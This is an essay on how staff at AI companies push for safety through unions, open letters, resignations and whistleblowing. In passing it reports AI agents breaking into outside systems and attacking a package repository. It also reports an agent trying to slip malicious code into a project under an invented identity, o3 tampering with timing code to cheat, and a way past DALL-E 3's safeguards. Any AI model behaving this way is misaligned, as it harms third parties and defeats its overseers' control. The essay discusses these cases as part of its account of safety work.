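Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. A CWU official later complained that management had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had acted in good faith. On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot that would bind the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites WIRED. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, expected about 1,200 London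 employees to vote soon. Another union, Prospect, has won the right to talk to Google's staff across Britain, according to Kelly (2026) in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*.

A victory might not give the staff what they most want. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) points out that British law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions. Google could therefore refuse to discuss its military customers. The right to refuse projects looks more promising because it concerns what an employee has to do at work. If the unions won it, a researcher-led safeguard would become an institutional one, because a refusal like the engineer's would no longer depend on a manager's goodwill and the right would remain after the present organisers had left.

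Working conditions also seem to attract more support than distant risks. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that over 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a programme that records employees' computer use to train AI. Only 62 of the first signatories of the statement Pacing the Frontier worked at Meta. The comparison is rough because the statement was aimed at people who work on frontier AI, but organisers who want many supporters might do well to begin with working conditions.

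OpenAI's staff have had some success without a union. In May 2026 they pressed the company about its links to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given it $25 million. On June 1 the company published a post distancing itself from the fund, which pleased employees, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) gives a similar account, based on internal messages.

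The post was a limited concession, because one of the fund's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". Some staff evidently weren't satisfied, and by July seven of them had given more than $215,000 to a rival fund that supports stricter safety rules, as Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

OpenAI made a bigger concession in October. It cancelled the release of a new model after researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests, and it temporarily stopped training its most advanced models, according to Dnews' *Παραιτήθηκε επικεφαλής ασφαλείας της OpenAI*. This is very close to what the engineer wants. It isn't clear whether the researchers organised or only reported what they had found, and managers may have needed little persuading because the company had just been through the Hugging Face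 incident.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the same month matters to organisers because of the work two of them were doing. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July statement made popular, and that Balesni was seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, and it agrees that monitoring needs an industry-wide commitment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Even so, anyone who tries to organise across companies after the dismissals will probably want written permission.

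### Bargaining power when AI writes the code

Most of Belfield's conditions for persuasion still hold. AI is far more prominent than it was in 2020, and CBS News cites a poll in which almost two-thirds of Americans said it was developing too quickly. Researchers also have access to decision-makers, since chief executives sign their statements. Policy is no longer at such an early stage, because several states and the EU have laws on frontier AI. But hardly anyone has written rules for slowing AI research, so experts can still shape them. They have much less influence over military contracts, where the government has already decided what it wants.

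The conditions for bargaining are worse. Unions remain rare, and Andrias puts membership in American professional and technical services at 1.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public within the next year. A walkout just before a share sale would greatly embarrass the company, which gives staff leverage, but many of them own equity and would lose money if the sale went badly.

The biggest change is in how much companies depend on skilled staff. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. If people still have to do the last tenth of the work, and the rest can't proceed without it, each engineer directs about ten times as much output as before, and ten times as much work stops when one walks out. So the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic could lose 90% of its engineers. Partial automation can increase engineers'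 bargaining power for a while.

That holds only as long as the remaining staff can't take over the work. Belfield thought that an AI company couldn't run on a skeleton crew, but a few loyal employees with thousands of AI agents might keep a product running for months. Agents can also explain unfamiliar code to new employees, which makes departing staff easier to replace. Once models can do the last tenth of the work as well, engineers will have very little leverage from striking.

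Power probably also shifts towards a small number of people. Writing code is easier to automate than deciding which experiments are worth running, and Alexander estimates that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each. A dozen of them could still put pressure on a company that a strike by a thousand other employees would barely affect. The engineer in the example runs tests and may not be one of these researchers, so a campaign for longer testing would need their support.

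Alexander warns that AI systems that do AI research could start to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, and urges researchers to organise while they have leverage. The date is a guess, but the advice doesn't depend much on it. Staff will keep the rights they win now even after they lose their bargaining power, provided that the company can't withdraw those rights.

### Rivals, antitrust and the people who didn't sign

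Companies' most common reply to calls for a slowdown is that someone else will race ahead. Chinese start-ups have competitive models, and American companies also fear each other. Pacing the Frontier accepts this and therefore asks for an international effort. Dean Ball, who signed it as an OpenAI employee, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

Alexander also suggests that staff at rival companies could make a deal themselves. For example, OpenAI's managers might want to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise do it first. OpenAI's staff could then ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike to stop Anthropic from building one. If both groups agreed to strike, neither company would need to fear that the other would build such a model first.

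A hypothetical example shows how staff could help companies keep to a joint slowdown. Suppose two companies each gain 6 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gets nothing. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2. Now suppose staff will strike against a company that breaks the slowdown, cutting its gain by 5 points. A company that races alone then gains only 5, less than the 6 from holding back, so both companies can keep to the deal. The threat fails if models can do the strikers' work, or if a third company has no organised staff. Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model.

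Antitrust law, which forbids certain agreements between competitors, is another obstacle. The New York Times reported that companies feared legal trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned the same problem when he signed the July statement. The state lawmakers who urged companies to coordinate can't exempt them from federal law. Alexander replies that agreements between unions attract less scrutiny than agreements between companies. He admits that his own example may be borderline legal but expects any court case to move slowly and bring good publicity. The legal risk, however, would fall on the employees rather than on Alexander, who is a blogger.

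Opponents can also question whom the organisers represent. By the first evening, only about 4% of staff at the three companies in Trask's count had signed Pacing the Frontier. The 98% vote at DeepMind counted only CWU members, and Google says it has also listened to employees who oppose a union. A ballot would settle whether the organisers represent staff at DeepMind's London office, but nothing similar is planned for the July statement.

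People who don't sign a letter haven't necessarily rejected it, since many never see it or fear the consequences. Mowshowitz adds that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed. A campaign can also win without a majority. The Maven campaign won when 3,000 of about 85,000 employees at Google's parent company, under 4%, had signed its letter. But a small group can only claim to speak for itself, and winning a concession doesn't show that most colleagues wanted it.

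The signatories of Pacing the Frontier don't all want the same thing. One OpenAI employee who signed opposes stopping AI development, while another, Micah Carroll, thinks the world may urgently need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believes that AI could destroy civilisation, complained that the statement was vague about the danger. Mowshowitz agrees that the vagueness was deliberate but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures. It will be a bigger problem if companies ever have to decide whether to slow down, because the statement doesn't specify when they should, and the signatories may turn out to disagree.

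## Resigning and speaking in public

A researcher who resigns in public can be as blunt as they like, unlike the signatories of a joint statement. But they lose their access to models, meetings and colleagues, and usually any say in what the company does next.

Resigning makes a warning more believable because someone who privately thinks the risks are small has little reason to leave a very well-paid job to exaggerate them. But resigning is evidence only of sincerity, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. The size of the sacrifice also varies a lot. A researcher who has been at a company for years may leave with shares worth millions, while a recent recruit may leave with none.

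### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can use its contracts with departing staff to make speaking out financially risky. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. According to the passage of Piper's report that Willison quotes, people who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested (already earned) equity.

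Companies often offer departing staff extra money in exchange for silence, and someone who refuses is no worse off than before. OpenAI instead threatened to take back past pay. Its contract did separate damage by forbidding former employees to reveal that it required their silence. If hundreds of former employees never criticise a company, an outsider who doesn't know about such a contract might reasonably conclude that few of them have complaints, even though silence required by a contract is no evidence of that.

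Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. According to AIWI, he risked losing equity worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. He said he had lost hope that OpenAI would act responsibly, and refusing to sign left him free to say so publicly.

Sam Altman apologised after Piper's report. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Vox then obtained documents, signed by Altman and other senior executives, that contained the threat. Executives often sign documents without reading every clause, so the signatures don't prove that he knew about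 it. The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because departing employees couldn't know whether it would.

OpenAI then told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed. It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing obligations. Kokotajlo kept his equity. AIWI cites a post on the online forum LessWrong which found that the agreements had bound over 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. More may have been released, since most people have no reason to announce it.

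### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Time, eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names. The thirteen argued that while governments did so little to hold AI companies to account, employees were among the few people who could. But they said confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns outside the company.

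They asked companies to accept four principles, which Stars and Stripes summarised in an article from the Washington Post. Companies have gone much further on some than on others:

1. Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity. OpenAI had promised most of this in May, before the letter appeared.
2. Current and former staff should have an anonymous way to raise concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic now have anonymous channels, though OpenAI's policy mostly leaves out former staff.
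3. Companies should support a culture of open criticism. Nobody can check this as easily as a contract, and the signs are mixed. Anthropic employees criticised their own company by name in September 2026, but the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October described a fearful workplace.
4. Companies should not retaliate against people who share confidential information to raise an alarm after other processes have failed. OpenAI hasn't accepted this, since its policy protects outside reports only if they go to government bodies.

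The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other processes had failed, and an employee who misjudged this could release something dangerous. But the first principle is worth much less without it, because a former employee can now call OpenAI reckless but may not be free to share the evidence.

AIWI credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing California's SB 53 and a proposed federal law on AI whistleblowers, but it also says in the same account that the direct link to policy is unknown, which seems the safer description.

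### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

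Coxon thought that people at the two companies continued for different reasons. In his view, many at OpenAI hadn't taken in how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but they believed that no rival would be as responsible, so they felt they had to get there first. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he was hopeful about agreements between American companies to control the pace. He thought that preventing a global race might require bigger sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He ended by urging researchers at the companies to use the moment to demand different conditions.

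Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his equity there would have vested after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He therefore gained nothing from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful. He also criticised OpenAI, even though he still owned equity in it and so had a financial reason to be lenient.

His criticism of Anthropic was milder than the headlines might suggest. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* likewise stresses that he called the companies' safety work too weak to withstand that pressure but never called it fake. The engineer in the example has a narrower complaint that is easier to prove, because the tests did stop.

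Two colleagues still at Anthropic soon backed Coxon, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making AI that is far more capable than people act as people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

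On Friday Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before, published his own reasons for leaving. On Saturday, September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". It set out a three-part plan, and Anthropic committed to the first part, giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. Demis Hassabis was more guarded, writing that the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

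### Did the resignation cause the call to slow down?

In the four days between Coxon's post and Amodei's essay, AI workers urged their executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times. The resignation could easily have affected when Amodei published.

But Amodei had been moving in this direction for months. Anthropic had called in early June for developers to slow down or suspend work, and he signed the staff statement on July 28, six weeks before Coxon resigned. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) recounts that Altman suggested in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, and said in September that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Hassabis had proposed an industry standards body in July, according to the journalist Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026).

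Amodei said he had become more cautious mainly because of AI's growing ability to improve itself and the break-in at Hugging Face. He didn't name the resignation among these reasons, but that is weak evidence that it played no part, since a chief executive would be unlikely to say publicly that a departing employee had forced him to act.

In the same week, on September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which a Claude model had broken into an outside system. Two days later, researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software package repository, in May. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) describes both incidents, and either could have led Amodei to act sooner.

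Amodei's position did change between July and September. The July statement committed no company to anything, while in the September essay he told companies to slow down and committed Anthropic to something specific. Coxon may have contributed to that step, but so may the incidents, and separating their effects would take something like dated drafts of the essay. The sequence is consistent with the resignation having hurried or strengthened a view Amodei already held, but it gives no reason to expect that a resignation would change the mind of an executive who disagreed.

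Earlier resignations with similar messages had much less effect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares how many people saw them:

| Resignation | Date | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 100 million within days |

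Lichtenberg attributes most of the difference to timing. By September the public had turned against the rapid building of data centres, and politicians were ready to respond. Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell".

A less flattering explanation is the availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for when a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so Coxon's huge audience is not a reason to believe him over Sharma. It is also a poor guide to how the engineer's resignation would be received, since that would more likely get a response like Sharma's or go unnoticed.

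### Speaking out while still employed

Hubinger and Marks showed that people can warn the public without resigning. Others followed within days. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Connor Leahy, who once decided against releasing his copy of GPT-2 and now works for the campaign group ControlAI, told the New York Times that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. He called the change "a bit of a dam break". Some current employees of AI companies have gone further than posting and given video testimony on frominside.ai, a site Reuters has reported on.

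Unlike people who have left, current employees know what the company is doing this month. When several of them confirm a former colleague's account, the company can't easily dismiss it as the view of one unhappy person. But they are still exposed to retaliation and have to explain why they haven't left. The computer scientist Cal Newport was more shocked by the endorsements than by the resignation, and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

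Critics have also long suspected that such warnings are marketing, because saying a technology might end the world makes it sound impressive. This could explain why an employee would say that AI is dangerously powerful, but it's a poor explanation of Hubinger's remark that Anthropic lacks a plan for controlling superintelligence, which could worry investors when the company is about to sell shares to the public.

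### Leaving or staying

According to Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, many safety researchers think that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

Objectors who resign may be replaced by people who don't object. Suppose twelve of the forty testers on the engineer's team object to the shortened tests and all twelve resign. If one in ten of their replacements feels the same way, the team will have about one objector left. That person may have nobody to organise with the next time managers shorten a test. A company can also reorganise the work after the people leading it leave. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, after co-leads Leike and Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024, and said it would redistribute the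 work.

This argument is much stronger for some jobs than for others. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so by leaving he stopped making his small contribution to the race he was warning about. When Benton left, Anthropic lost someone who was trying to make its models safer. A safety researcher therefore needs a better reason to resign, such as evidence that managers ignore the team's findings, or a more useful job elsewhere.

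Benton thought he had found one at METR. He doubts that governments will be willing to restrain AI companies while nobody outside can see what those companies are doing, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep their promises about access, an evaluator at METR could see much of what an employee sees without depending on the company for a salary. Leaving would then mean giving up much less inside knowledge. But the companies made those promises voluntarily, and evaluators would still have no authority to stop a launch.

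Some former insiders go on to start or lead organisations. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. Of the six named whistleblowers whose cases AIWI studied, three founded organisations that work on AI accountability. Another of the six, Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases but still cannot find work. These people are already publicly known, so the count probably misses researchers who left, spoke out and were ignored.

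In the 2019 British survey that Belfield cited, AI workers were fairly willing to leave their jobs, but that finding is now out of date. Nolan reports that share sales could value Anthropic at close to $2 trillion and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion, so employees who leave before their equity vests can lose a fortune. The same valuations make it easier for employees with vested equity to live without a job.

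A less obvious risk of staying is that an employee who plans to object at the right moment can keep putting it off while their shares vest. They can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them leave, and by trying internal routes first, as Jack Poulson did for about a month before he left Google. A credible threat to resign can also win concessions, but the employee loses that leverage once they resign.

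### The charge of spreading fear

The software engineer Bryan Cantrill thinks Coxon's warning was irresponsible. In "The contagion of fear", an essay that Willison quotes at length, Cantrill admits that he once caused a needless panic among less technical people. He argues that the public trusts experts because it can't assess claims about AI for itself, so experts must be most careful when they raise an alarm. Coxon mentioned bioweapons capable of causing extinction and attacks on critical infrastructure, but he is not an expert on either and didn't explain how they would happen. A reporter at Fortune (2026) similarly complained that such posts leave people anxious and unsure what to do.

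Cantrill is right that a career in pretraining doesn't qualify anyone to predict an extinction. But much of Coxon's post was about what his colleagues believe and how the companies behave, and he had expert first-hand knowledge of both. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that the belief was sincere. It also extends beyond Anthropic. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Cantrill could fairly answer that those researchers aren't experts on extinction either.

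The part about hacking had become much less speculative by September. Besides the attacks on Hugging Face and RubyGems, the British government's AI Security Institute found 19 cases in 122 test runs in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project and invented a second person to vouch for it. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, and the attempts failed. This is good evidence that agents will attack real targets unprompted. It falls far short of showing that they could kill everyone, and it doesn't address Cantrill's request that somebody ask a biologist about the bioweapons.

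Benton wants companies to report safety incidents and near-misses, disclose how far they have automated their own research, and let independent assessors check whether they meet minimum standards. People can support these measures without deciding whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 0.1%.

Specific facts, such as which tests a model failed or how long the testers had, would answer Cantrill even better. But employees have promised to keep most of those facts confidential, and the promise normally still applies after they leave. The engineer could resign and call the company reckless, but might still not be free to say that the tests stopped after six days.

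## Taking information to officials and journalists

The fact that the tests stopped after six days is more useful to an outsider than the engineer's opinion of the company. A regulator could demand to know why they stopped, and a journalist could look for another tester to confirm that they did.

A disclosure usually goes roughly like this:

1. The engineer discovers the problem and separates what they saw from what they only heard.
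2. They report it to a manager or through a formal channel.
3. The company rejects the concern, or doesn't answer before the launch.
4. A lawyer explains which disclosures the law protects and what the engineer's contracts forbid.
5. The engineer chooses a recipient, such as a regulator, a legislator or a journalist.
6. They hand over the information, with or without their name.
7. The recipient investigates, and the company may try to find out who talked.
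8. The company changes something or doesn't, and the engineer lives with the consequences.

AIWI would have the engineer consult a lawyer before reporting a concern even internally, because the engineer's protection can depend on what they have signed and already said. That seems sensible for anyone who expects to go outside the company eventually, but excessive for a concern that a manager might resolve the same afternoon.

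In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker studied well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report outside. At least two-thirds first spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Waiting up to a year is fairly quick when the wrongdoing goes on for years, as it often did in these cases, but far too slow when an AI model is due to launch in a week.

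### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, went through most of these steps. He didn't work on the image generator Copilot Designer but tested it in his spare time. His letter warning a board committee about it, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), describes the steps he took.

On December 1, 2023, he told his managers about a flaw that let him get past some of the safeguards on DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Copilot Designer. They told him to also report it through an internal system for security incidents. According to the reply he shared with GeekWire, staff closed the case the same day because the flaw didn't seem to affect Microsoft's network or accounts, and suggested he report it through OpenAI's website. He wrote to OpenAI on December 9 but received no reply.

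On December 14 Jones published a letter on LinkedIn that urged OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3, and he told his managers about it. Soon afterward, his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete the letter immediately and wait for an explanation. He deleted it, and he says he asked for the explanation repeatedly over the next month but never got one.

In late January 2024, fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, and the news site 404 Media linked them to a group that used Microsoft's image tool. On January 30, Jones wrote to two senators, a member of the House of Representatives and Washington state's attorney general. Microsoft and OpenAI responded that they had investigated his report and that his technique did not get past their safety filters. Microsoft added that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to him, and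 Jones replied by quoting the message that had closed his case.

In February he met Senate committee staff and wrote a post on an internal Microsoft forum that received over 70,000 views. On March 6 he wrote to the board committee and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers. By then his complaint was much broader. He gave the board more than 200 examples of worrying images and reported that the prompt "car accident" had produced a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product, or at least add warnings and raise the age rating of its Android app.

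The companies' denial and Jones's later complaint could both be true, because the denial concerned one technique for defeating the filters, and someone who types "car accident" isn't trying to defeat them. The broadcaster CNBC reproduced images like those Jones described, according to AIWI's *Shane Jones*.

The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reports, citing CNBC, that by March 8 Microsoft had blocked requests for pictures of teenagers with assault rifles and the prompt "pro choice", which had produced disturbing images. Jones had described both problems in an internal post on February 14, and his prompts still worked three weeks later. Microsoft acted within about two days of the press coverage, so outside attention very probably prompted the changes. The changes were narrow, though, and the tool could still generate violent car crash scenes.

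Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer. The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter but declined to say more (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). There is no public sign that the FTC acted. AIWI found no record that Jones had a lawyer. He kept his job, and OpenAI later thanked him publicly for reporting a different flaw.

Jones's letter to the board also shows how a company can lose track of a concern without anyone intending to suppress it. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that reached five employees. People who wrote to it got no tracking number, and Jones knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office didn't forward reports about the product to the product's team. This is Jones's account, but a company could quickly check most of it. He contrasted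 the arrangement with Microsoft's handling of cybersecurity incidents, which the company had tracked for decades.

Jones was complaining about a product that anyone could use, so a reporter could type in the same prompts and see the result. The engineer lacks that advantage, because nobody outside the company can observe that a test stopped early.

### Regulators, legislators and journalists

Jones tried all three kinds of recipient, and they offer quite different things:

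| Recipient | Secrecy | Expertise | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Usually keeps the source's name and the report confidential | Often good, but spread over few staff | Can demand documents and seek penalties, within the laws it enforces |
| Legislator | Depends on the office, which may want a public hearing | Mostly generalists, with some help from committee staff | Can question executives and change the law, but can't stop a launch |
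| Journalist | Protects the source but publishes the information | Varies, though reporters can consult experts | None except publicity |

A regulator seems the obvious choice for someone who wants to stay out of the news, but one drawback is the queue of other tips. The SEC, the American financial regulator, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 employees sift them, which is about 500 to 830 tips each. An office that dealt only with AI would receive far fewer tips, but its staff would need much longer to judge each one.

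The other drawback is that regulators can act only on what their laws cover. Jones seems to have understood this. His letter to the FTC focused on missing warnings and an age rating he thought misled parents, which are matters for a consumer regulator, and he left most of his criticism of Microsoft's internal processes for the board. The engineer could similarly report any false statement the company published about its short tests, since an official with no power over the tests themselves might still be able to act on the statement.

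Legislators are a good choice for concerns that no existing law covers, but they are slow, and the staff members Jones met could not order Microsoft to do anything. A journalist is much faster and can also report on conduct that breaks no law. But once an article appears, the company knows that someone has talked and can prepare its answers before any official asks. Someone who goes to a regulator first can still go to a journalist later, but going to a journalist first gives up the chance of a quiet inquiry. That is a reason to start with the regulator if there is time and the regulator has some authority over the problem.

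### The disclosures about OpenAI's tests

The people who disclosed in April 2025 that OpenAI had shortened its safety tests had little to gain from going to a regulator, so they talked to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* points out that no mandatory global rules on safety testing existed then, and that companies had made only voluntary commitments to the American and British authorities. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the tests, including someone who was testing the new model, o3.

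Besides the cut from six months to days, they described details that only people close to the work would know:

- Testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the earlier six-month period.
- OpenAI sometimes tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model from before the end of its development, and then released a later version.
- OpenAI had promised to test whether people could adapt its models for purposes such as making biological weapons. This takes extra training on specialised data, and OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models.

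If a similar capability also took two months to find, a team with six days would have to work about ten times as fast to catch it. Automation could provide some of that speed, and OpenAI said it had. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. One tester told the newspaper that the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved, and called the new approach "reckless", according to City AM.

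Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, summarised the newspaper's report on April 11. Five days later OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3, which describes the model's tests and allows part of the story to be checked. The evaluation group METR had worked on earlier checkpoints for 15 days, but OpenAI had also given outside assessors the final launch candidates, not only unfinished versions.

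METR wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and that more time generally improves an evaluation. AIWI treats this as corroboration, but it is only partial. A correction in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* makes clear that METR did not mean it had less time for o3 than for o1, OpenAI's previous flagship. METR's 15 days are also consistent with "days" for some testers and a little more for others.

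Even in 15 days, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its attempts at tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that timed its work. METR did not conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk. The disclosures were probably accurate about how OpenAI tested its models, but there is no public evidence that the shorter tests missed a serious danger. The engineer would be in much the same position, able to describe the testing but not to show that it missed something serious.

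The disclosures don't seem to have gotten the testers more time. AIWI credits them with prompting scrutiny in Congress and changing the debate about OpenAI's safety framework, but OpenAI released o3 anyway, and testers were still making similar complaints in 2026. Microsoft had reacted to Jones's publicity in about two days, perhaps because blocking a few prompts takes almost no effort. Restoring months of testing would have delayed OpenAI's most important product while its rivals kept going.

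This gap has since partly closed, because the same eight people could now also take their evidence to the EU's AI Office. In the United States, they would still depend mainly on publicity.

### Why insiders speak anonymously

All eight people stayed anonymous, as insiders who talk to the press about AI companies now usually do. AIWI tracked 30 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, judged that 16 concerned AI safety, and published those. Each case had between one and more than 30 sources, most of whom spoke to established newspapers or technology sites.

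People who speak to journalists anonymously do so mainly because they fear retaliation. A tester who criticises a company in a newspaper under their own name may find it hard to keep testing its models, and people who have promised confidentiality may also fear a lawsuit. Speaking as a group helps, because a reporter can check each account against the others and the company has more trouble working out who said what.

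AIWI's list is rather broad, however. One entry, about OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profit critics, relies largely on the named leaders of those organisations and on an OpenAI employee who objected publicly. The sources for another, about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, included senior government officials. A third is about slow progress on building data centres. The sixteen cases are good evidence that insiders often talk to reporters, but not all of them are whistleblowing about safety in the usual sense.

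Some of these disclosures had clear results. After Reuters reported on Meta's rules for chatbots and children, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation.

Other results are harder to attribute. In February 2026 the Washington Post published an article in which former employees of Elon Musk's company xAI and his social network X described repeated warnings that the company's AI could produce sexual images of children. French police raided xAI's offices days later, and AIWI lists the raid among the article's consequences. But AIWI also describes French criminal investigations into the company that followed an article from September 2025, so the police probably didn't need the Post's article to plan the raid.

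Anonymity isn't permanent. Employers investigate leaks, and they have records of who had access to what. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing a single source, that OpenAI had used a special version of ChatGPT to help identify employees with access to leaked information. Companies can use the same methods for legitimate reasons, such as finding someone who sold trade secrets to a rival. But an employee who wants to report a danger can't know beforehand whether the company will treat them differently from someone who sold secrets.

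Anonymity also has less obvious drawbacks. Officials can't easily ask an anonymous source follow-up questions, and readers can't judge whether the source has a grudge. Beri and Baker suggest that going public can protect people because it makes retaliation easier to see. If the company later dismisses an anonymous source, that person may struggle to show that managers knew about the disclosure.

### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

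Beri and Baker provide the best data on what happens to people after they speak up, though none of their cases involves a frontier AI developer. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews and press reports.

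| Outcome | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Some form of retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to the person's career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on the career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to the career | 17–30% |

The figures are ranges because the researchers couldn't establish the outcome in every case. The lower figure includes only the cases where they could, and the upper figure adds those where they couldn't.

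Nearly all of these whistleblowers seemed to have moral motives, but at least a third also seemed to hold a grudge. Someone whose boss has ignored a safety warning for a year has a moral reason to speak out and good reason to be angry. A company can therefore often find evidence that a whistleblower is bitter, even when the whistleblower is telling the truth.

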